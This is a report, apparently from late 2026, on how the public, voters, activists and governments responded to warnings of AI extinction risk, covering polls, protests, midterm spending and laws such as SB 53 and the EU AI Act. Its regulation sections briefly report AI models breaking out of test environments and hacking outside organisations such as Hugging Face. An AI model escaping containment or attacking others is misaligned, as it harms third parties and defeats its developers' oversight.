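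One source of error is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement largely regardless of its content. Agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection, and some people feel that it is more polite. The bias probably inflated the share of voters who endorsed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, which was 70%, since the pollster read them one sentence and asked whether they agreed. But it can't explain all of that agreement, because many people don't agree with the sentence. Kestin and Soares note that when students at Harvard asked 273 undergraduates about the same sentence in 2024, about 40% agreed.

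People who have never thought about human extinction will usually still answer a question about it, and they may make up their answer on the spot from a film, a headline or a general feeling about technology. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023, warned that questions on such an unfamiliar subject might produce "pseudo-opinions" instead of real attitudes. It also pointed out that respondents who say they are "concerned" might mean that extinction is probable, that it would be bad, or that the thought makes them anxious, so someone can truthfully say they are concerned while thinking extinction very unlikely.

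To separate these meanings, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, including extinction. It estimated that 72% worried a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. In the same month, 46% told YouGov they were concerned about extinction. The question about daily worry is probably the better guide to behaviour, as the tornado study suggests.

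The wording changes the result dramatically even within a few months of 2023, when people had much the same news to go on.

| What respondents said in 2023 | Pollster and month | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | YouGov, August, reported by WIOD | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April | 46% |
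| AI is likely to cause extinction, with no time limit | YouGov, reported by Rethink Priorities | 44% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April | 22% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April | 9% |
| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities, April | 4% |

A careful sceptic could agree with the top row, since it only requires accepting that something is possible at some point in the future. The share who think extinction likely halves with a time limit of 50 years and falls to 9% with a limit of 10 years. Some of these differences come from different pollsters, samples and answer options, but the drop between 50 years and 10 does not, because the same people answered both questions.

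In the last row, respondents had to choose one cause from a list. Agreement bias could not raise AI's share, because there was no statement to agree with. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic also ranked above AI, which 4% chose. The poll is three and a half years old, and the order may well have changed since. The 4% is only the minimum share who believe in the danger, because someone who chose nuclear war may still think AI is likely to cause extinction.

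Time limits could explain much of the two-by-two table. A voter who expects AI to end humanity in a century has no obvious reason to put it above rent in a congressional election. Many of the people who answered "likely" in The Argument's poll may be voters like this.

Other evidence suggests that people hold fairly stable views on the question. After its first poll in April 2023, YouGov worried that asking about the pause letter first had led respondents towards a gloomy answer. It ran the question again without mentioning the letter and added an option to call the outcome impossible. YouGov reports that 10% chose that option, but 18% were still very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, the same 46% total as in the first poll. If respondents had been purely guessing, their answers would probably have been easier to shift.

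Annenberg's panel provides a different test, because the same 1,241 people answered in both spring and summer 2026. The correlation between a person's two answers on AI's overall effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 means that everyone kept the same relative position and 0 means that the first answer did not help predict the second. The correlation was 0.66 for a factual question, how often people had used AI in the past month. People were therefore about as consistent in their opinion of AI as in reports of their own habits. They did not answer a question about extinction, and views on something so remote may well be less stable.

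People who say they know more about AI tend to worry more about it. MarketingProfs reports that 49% of those who say they know a great deal are concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who felt they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. This counts against the idea that the worry comes mainly from people who have never considered the subject, although people can misjudge how much they know.

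Part of what pollsters record as fear of AI, however, may be an older unease about technology in general. In another survey, YouGov asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned, about the same as for AI. Some respondents must have had AI in mind, and others nuclear weapons.

Most Americans probably have a real but vague belief that AI is dangerous. The share who firmly expect it to cause human extinction within their lifetimes is probably well below 27%, though that could still be millions of people.

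### What hearing a warning does to concern

Experiments can isolate the effect of the warnings, which polls taken before and after 2023 can't do because so much else happened to AI in the same years. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes three experiments by the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues at the University of Zurich, published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. In total, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain took part online. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which prevents them from choosing an analysis because it gives an interesting result.

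In the study, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about the harms AI is already causing. The study was designed to test a common complaint about the extinction warnings, that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from those immediate harms. People worried much more about the immediate harms in every case, including after they had read about the end of humanity.

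Warnings therefore make the people who read them more concerned about what they describe. The experiments also make it less likely that low concern about extinction in ordinary life reflects a fixed refusal to take in bad news. But reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from living with them for three years, and the sharp fall in YouGov's figures by the end of 2024 suggests that concern can fade. Gilardi and colleagues also measured concern, not salience. Their participants could worry about bias, job losses and extinction all at once, whereas a voter who can choose only two issues has to leave out others that also worry them.

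Greg Kestin and Nate Soares studied the effect of much greater exposure to warnings about AI at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, whose book about AI is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and afterwards.

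The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after the event. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates how persuasive the event was, because people chose from bands such as "40–60%" and "60–80%" and the median could only move in large steps. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

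This audience was very different from the public. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they arrived thinking extinction or something close to it was as likely as not. When 1,321 AI researchers were asked a similar question in 2023, their median answer was 5%. The audience may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two people running the survey. Still, of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. That agrees with the Zurich experiments, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public can't take in the idea of AI catastrophe.

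Neither study measured whether people ranked AI above the cost of living afterwards. At Harvard, 93% already agreed before the talk that extinction risk should be a global priority, so that share had little room to rise, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

### Has AI become more salient since 2023?

Worry about AI has grown in some respects. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey in late June, shows that Americans have become more concerned about AI over the years and that worry about job losses is rising. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers fear technology will make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expect AI to do them more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025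 to 55% in March 2026, and was still 53% in September.

Changes in how highly people rank AI are harder to trace. AP-NORC's 35% and The Argument's 6% can't show a trend because neither has a comparable figure from 2023. Results from Gallup's open question can be compared over the past year, and they have barely changed. Two surveys in a row at 1% might be the start of a rise, but Gallup rounds to whole numbers, so a change from 0.4% to 0.5% is enough to turn a blank in its table into a 1. AI probably matters more to voters than it did in 2023, when it had only just gained mass attention, but the polls do not show that extinction has become a leading concern for more than a few of them.

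Opinion has changed fastest on data centres near people's homes. In Annenberg's panel, opposition to new ones in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while views of AI's overall effect on the country hardly changed. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks that dangers from AI stay theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move very fast. He compares this with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI will become a leading issue only after a crisis.

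## What have members of the public done?

Far more people have signed something in response to warnings of AI catastrophe than have acted in any other way. Signing is the easiest way to act, and participation drops steeply as actions demand more of people. The biggest protests about catastrophic risk have drawn hundreds of people, or perhaps a thousand. Many more Americans have fought the construction of data centres, but mostly for reasons unrelated to extinction.

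### Signing, writing and joining

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, has 134,015 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute. The statement's website has shown 71,390, probably an earlier count, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected. Either figure is more than double the 31,810 signatures on the March 2023 letter.

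Petitions to American legislators have attracted fewer people. By autumn 2026, 29,455 people had signed Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, which calls for a binding federal law on AI safety. On Resistbot, which delivers users' letters to officials, 1,394 people had sent *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It's Too Late*. Another 1,309 had sent *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which backs a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Of those, 1,235 sent it within one week in September. These counts exclude people who wrote to or phoned legislators on their own.

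People also joined campaigns. Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that the British branch of PauseAI gained tens of thousands of sign-ups within days in September 2026. PauseAI was founded in 2023 to press for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. The sign-ups came just after news of AI agents hacking companies and of warnings that AI had a 10% chance of causing human extinction by the end of the decade. Unlike the 2023 texts, these warnings included a date. Disaster researchers would expect a deadline to speed up the response, although the hacking stories may have had as much effect.

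Signing up is still a small commitment. If at least 20,000 people joined in September, at most one in twenty of them attended the group's London rally two months later, even if everyone there had joined that month.

Boycotts have been about issues other than AI catastrophe. The QuitGPT campaign of early 2026 urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions mainly because of OpenAI's ties to the Trump administration. The largest donations to influence AI policy came from the industry and its investors, through the political committees described below.

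### Protests

Two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, and one of them now directs the British branch. By October of that year, the movement was planning a day of protest in seven places across six countries, which *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* advertised to supporters.

The first sizeable march took place in London on 28 February 2026, when protesters walked past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI. The group's later review, *One year of PauseAI UK*, gives about the same number. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), however, a volunteer recalls marching with thousands. The lower number is more credible, since organisers rarely understate their own turnout.

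On 21 November 2026 PauseAI held what it called its largest rally so far, again in London. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts the crowd at around 1,000 without saying who counted it. The Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı refers to hundreds in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026). The largest turnout both reports support is therefore several hundred, and 1,000 is the highest plausible claim for any protest focused on catastrophic risk.

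American protests have been smaller but more widespread. About two dozen people attended a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco on 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On 20 October, activists held a walkout across 50 cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. About two dozen people again took part in San Francisco (KQED, 2026, *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*). If that turnout was typical, roughly 1,200 people took part nationwide. Other sites may have drawn more, but a decent crowd would be expected in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

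Not all of these people were protesting about extinction. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including the Women's March, a nurses' union and the climate group Sunrise Movement, and one placard outside OpenAI called for "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, telling the crowd at the February march in London that they had come with different concerns, including safety, labour and art. Hundreds marched in London again on 5 December 2026, some under the slogan "Stop AI before it stops us". But one of the organisers, Pull The Plug, recruited marchers through a page called *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, which gives misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage as reasons to come and does not mention extinction.

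Only a few people have gone further. In September 2025 one man went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and two others did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Police have arrested members of Stop AI, a small Californian group, for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Changing career can be a greater sacrifice than any of these, but career changes are hard to count, and the best-known cases involve people inside the industry. Care2's petition, for example, mentions an Anthropic engineer who resigned publicly, warning about the race between laboratories.

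The movement has grown from two people on a London pavement to several hundred in three years, but it is still far smaller than the number of people who tell pollsters they are worried.

### Using AI while fearing it

Hundreds of millions of people have started using AI. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 67% of American adults surveyed in February and March had used AI at least a few times in the past month. It also reports that 42% expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative, while 17% expected it to be positive.

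The 67% and the 42% add up to 109%, so at least 9% of Americans both use AI regularly and expect it to do harm. The true share is probably much larger. If using AI and expecting harm were unrelated, the overlap would be about 28%.

We shouldn't doubt that these users mean what they say just because they use chatbots. Suppose a woman believes that the dam above her town is going to fail. Staying in her house would give us some reason to doubt her belief, but continuing to buy the dam's electricity would not, because switching supplier would not hold back the water. Similarly, giving up ChatGPT would not make anyone safer, because the warnings are about future systems that would endanger everyone, including people who have never used AI. A subscription does help pay for the next model, but a single cancellation makes almost no difference, and the person who cancels may fall behind colleagues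 who still use ChatGPT.

Some kinds of use would be more informative. Someone who lets an AI agent handle their bank account presumably trusts that agent not to empty it, though even this shows only what they think of that product today.

People who like AI may also want it regulated. Annenberg found that 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 65% of all adults.

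### The 2026 midterms

Voting is another easy way to act on a warning, if there is a candidate who shares the concern. The American congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which AI companies and their critics spent heavily. They spent through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future, which got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI's investors, wanted a single national framework instead of separate state rules. Public First wanted states to keep their authority over AI, developers of advanced systems to disclose their plans in advance, and whistleblowers to have legal protection, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). ArcaMax (2026) reports that one network had links to OpenAI and the other to Anthropic,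 so this was partly a contest between two AI companies. The groups said they had raised more than $200 million, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Spending had reached $43.3 million by late June, according to figures from the campaign-finance tracker OpenSecrets in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million over the whole primary season, including $21.3 million supporting and opposing Alex Bores. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had written an AI regulation bill, was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. He lost in June and said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

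His defeat is the closest thing to a direct test of how voters respond to a candidate known for AI regulation. It is a poor test because the result of a single primary in a heavily Democratic district has many other causes, and spending on the race was extraordinarily high.

The AI super PACs mostly avoided close contests in the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the super PACs as changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, and so did their largest general election bet, a candidate in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public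 First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

Public First had an obvious interest in that reading, and there are several reasons to doubt it. One is that Republicans did badly across the country. Democrats won control of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats, as Friedman (2026) notes in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*. A committee that backed Republicans in close races would have lost most of those races whatever its positions.

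Some of the most striking figures also combine AI money with cryptocurrency money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But a longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), reports that $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The most expensive defeat, in Ohio, was a loss for the crypto super PACs.

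The advertisements also gave voters little chance to express a view on AI. ArcaMax quotes one that praised an Oregon congresswoman for "standing up to big pharma" and fighting for local jobs. This suggests that the networks' strategists, who could afford plenty of polling, did not think campaigning on either side of the AI debate was the best way to win a seat. It is not evidence that the public was indifferent to AI, because super PACs often advertise on whatever moves voters.

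The election is therefore weak evidence of how voters respond to warnings of catastrophe, but better evidence of how they respond to local data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped to shape several key races.

### Data centres

In September 2026 Quinnipiac found that 72% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their community and 21% would support one, according to EconoTimes. Annenberg had found less opposition earlier in the year, partly because it offered a neutral option, which 30% chose in its first survey.

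Many people have acted on this opinion by organising neighbours, speaking at planning meetings and suing developers. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted 142 groups campaigning in 24 states between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that projects worth $18 billion were blocked and others worth $46 billion were delayed amid local opposition during that period. For the following three months, it estimated that projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed. Developers sometimes drop or postpone projects for other reasons, so local opposition may not explain every case. Still, no protest about extinction has achieved anything comparable, and these figures predate the sharp rise in opposition during 2026.

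People who oppose data centres mostly object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise, and the small number of permanent jobs left after construction, rather than seeking to slow AI down. Their opposition could still slow it, since the most advanced models need vast amounts of computing power. In Annenberg's survey, only 14% expected AI to have a good effect on household utility costs. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans have become more concerned over the past year about AI's effect on the environment.

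The polls also suggest that fear of catastrophe is not the main reason people oppose local data centres. Opposition rose in Annenberg's panel without a matching change in views of AI overall, and the 72% majority opposed is too large to consist only of liberals, the group whose worry about extinction has grown.

The motives can still overlap. A resident who fears that AI will take her job or end the world may find it easier to talk about the water supply at a planning meeting, because officials can reject a project over water but have no power to consider extinction. The polls can't show how many people are in this position.

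Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Disaster research would predict much the same, because a proposed data centre gives residents several things that the 2023 warnings did not. They know where it would be built, when the hearing is and who will make the decision. They can also watch their neighbours turn up, and they have seen other towns win.

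### Is so little action unusual?

Whether the public has done unusually little about AI depends on how much people do about dangers they already understand. The average household in the survey by Wood and colleagues had taken only 30% of the precautions it was asked about, even after decades of hurricanes and official advice. Most homeowners in California have no earthquake insurance, although they know that earthquakes happen there.

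The United States has about 170 million registered voters, so the 27% who told The Argument's pollsters that AI was likely to cause extinction represent roughly 46 million people. The table compares that number with the petition counts, generously assuming that every signature came from one of those people.

| Act | People | Share of voters who think extinction likely |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the call to prohibit superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | 134,015 | About 1 in 340 |
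| Signing a petition for a federal safety law (Care2) | 29,455 | About 1 in 1,600 |
| Sending Congress a letter for binding regulation (Resistbot) | 1,394 | About 1 in 33,000 |

These shares are far below 30%, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. Wood and colleagues asked people what they had done for any reason, so a household that owned a torch and some tinned food may have counted as prepared. The table counts responses to single campaigns that most people have never heard of. A survey that asked people whether they had ever signed, written, given or voted because of AI would certainly find a larger share. Many of the 46 million also probably do not hold the belief firmly.

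Some of the gap would probably remain even with better data, because a household can prepare for an earthquake by itself but can't do the same for an AI catastrophe. The response to AI is extremely weak if judged as household preparation, but much less surprising if judged as political action on a shared danger, where most people leave the work to a small minority.

However, larger movements have formed around shared dangers. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) looks for lessons in the campaign of the early 1980s to freeze the nuclear arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union. As many as a million people joined the campaign's protest in New York in June 1982, about a thousand times the highest estimate for any protest about AI catastrophe. As individuals, they could do no more to stop a nuclear war than people today can do to stop a dangerous AI system, but they had a simple demand for two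 governments and had known what the weapons could do since the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945.

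## What have governments done since 2023, and does it amount to follow-through?

In 2023 and 2024, governments responded to warnings of AI catastrophe mostly with declarations, new institutes and testing agreements that companies could leave at will. Binding safety duties then took effect in Europe and California, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models. The complaint that little policy followed the warnings was mostly fair at the end of 2024 but is now out of date. However, several of the recent measures came from worries about hackers rather than extinction, and the new laws have had little effect so far.

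Government measures fall into five grades according to how much they constrain anyone. The lowest is a statement of concern, which commits nobody to anything specific. The second is a new institution, which takes money and staff. The third is voluntary testing, in which companies let officials examine their models but can refuse. The fourth is a binding duty, which a company must meet or face a penalty. The highest is the power to block a model's release or order its withdrawal. The top two grades clearly count as follow-through. A new institution counts to the extent that a government funds it, while voluntary testing takes some of a company's time but doesn't bind it.

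| Measure | Grade | Who has to do what | Does it address catastrophic risk? | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Statement of concern | 28 countries promise to cooperate | Yes | Further summits |
| British and American institutes, 2023 | New institution, voluntary testing | Companies may submit models | Yes | Regular tests before release |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Binding duty | Developers of the largest models report safety tests | Partly | Used until Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
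| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Binding duty | Developers prevent mass-casualty harm | Yes | None, because the governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Binding duty | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Yes | In force, but did not cover the first major incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Binding duty | Much the same as SB 53 | Yes | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding duty, power to stop a model | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks | Yes | Requests for information |
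| Trump's June order, 2026 | Voluntary testing | Developers may give the government early access | Only cyberattacks | Framework finished but secret |
| Export controls on Anthropic, 2026 | Power to stop a model | Anthropic cuts off foreign users | Only cyberattacks | Used once, for 18 days |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 2026 | Statement of concern | Countries would agree on four principles | Yes | Not yet agreed |

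### Declarations and testing institutes

Britain's early response is the easiest to trace to the warnings. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, commented on the Center for AI Safety's statement soon after its release, announced a global summit the following week, and quoted the statement in a speech that October. The summit was held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries that signed its declaration, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and meet again, but the declaration did not require them to pass any laws.

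At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises. They agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below limits that they set themselves. Governments could not enforce these promises. By the Paris summit of February 2025, attention had moved to economic opportunity, and Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration.

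Sunak's government also founded the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The institute grew out of a taskforce with about £100 million of public money. The United States set up a similar institute within its standards agency. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before release.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the British institute and the American government among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards on its Fable 5 model before launch. But the institutes cannot stop a company from refusing to be tested or from releasing a model despite alarming results.

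Both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute still studies loss of control over AI. In November 2026 it told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

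### An American duty that lasted less than 15 months

President Biden imposed the first binding duty on 30 October 2023. His executive order used the Defense Production Act to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was more than any model was then known to have used. The reports had to cover how the company was protecting the model from theft and how the model had performed in safety tests. The Commerce Department began collecting them within months.

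The order did not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly in the tests. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, counts only two main kinds of regulation in the order, one for AI companies and one for cloud computing companies. He considers both small compared with what President Trump has done since.

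Trump had campaigned against the order as a hindrance to innovation, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The evidence that AI could be dangerous had not weakened in the meantime, but voters had elected a president who wanted less regulation.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature tried to go much further in 2024 with SB 1047. Of all the bills, it is the most directly linked to the statement on extinction, because the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, co-sponsored it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to plan against mass-casualty harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue developers that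 broke the rules.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, used their recommendations to write a milder one, SB 53 (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). It passed in 2025 by 29 votes to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025).

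SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. According to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*, the law defines catastrophic risk as a significant, foreseeable danger from weapons, major cyberattacks or a developer losing control of its model that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. This threshold is much lower than human extinction, but the definition includes the scenario that the 2023 signers feared most.

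The law also covers models that a company uses internally before releasing them. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

In practice, SB 53 requires a company to tell the public how it will manage catastrophic risks and then follow that plan, but it does not let officials block a model. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier proposals would have required outside audits and, for some systems, a "kill switch", but neither requirement survived. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry helped to weaken the law.

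New York followed a similar path. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to replace the ban with duties much like California's. From January 2027, when the act takes effect, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Alex Bores, the assembly member whose campaign for Congress attracted so much AI money, co-wrote the act. Illinois has since enacted a law too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, finds that all three states have concentrated on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

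In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. California's SB 53 did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), probably because the law treats loss of control as a reportable incident only when someone dies or is hurt. Wiener called the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

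### Attempts to override the states

Since 2025, Republicans in Washington have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were promoting similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

When Congress did not act, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. The law firm DWT (2025) says the order aimed to win "the AI race" by pre-empting or penalising burdensome state rules. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A White House legislative framework in March 2026 and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement in July had the same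 aim. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law.

The pressure may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, while facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The 2024 act was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so its weakening shows little about how governments respond to warnings of catastrophe.

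The federal bills are more relevant because their sponsors want to replace state safety rules with national ones. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have undergone audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

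The same two representatives then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which cover most of what California, New York and Illinois have regulated. But Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand. Democrats take over the House in January, so Trahan's version has a better chance than it would have had in the summer. Congress is now partly debating which level of government should regulate catastrophic risk, whereas in early 2025 many members argued that none should.

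### The European Union

The EU AI Act is the strongest law on catastrophic risk now in force. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. All developers of these models must document them. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following the official code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks they must assess.

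For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, examine models and fine companies up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

The Commission has been slow to use these powers. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after both disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that officials were preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

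The cases may also fail because the AI Act exempts research and the hacks happened during tests inside the companies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the hacks could still count as a failure to assess risk, but lawyers had already disputed whether the act reaches that far, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

This weakness matters more for loss of control than for most other dangers. A company can test a new car on a closed track, where an accident is unlikely to hurt the public, but a sufficiently capable AI system might escape during testing, before its developer had put it on the market. The first serious incident to test the California and EU laws happened at this stage, and it is doubtful whether either law applies.

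### The American turn in 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration took two steps that fit poorly with its opposition to regulation. The first was Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* reports that an earlier proposal set the period at 90 days.

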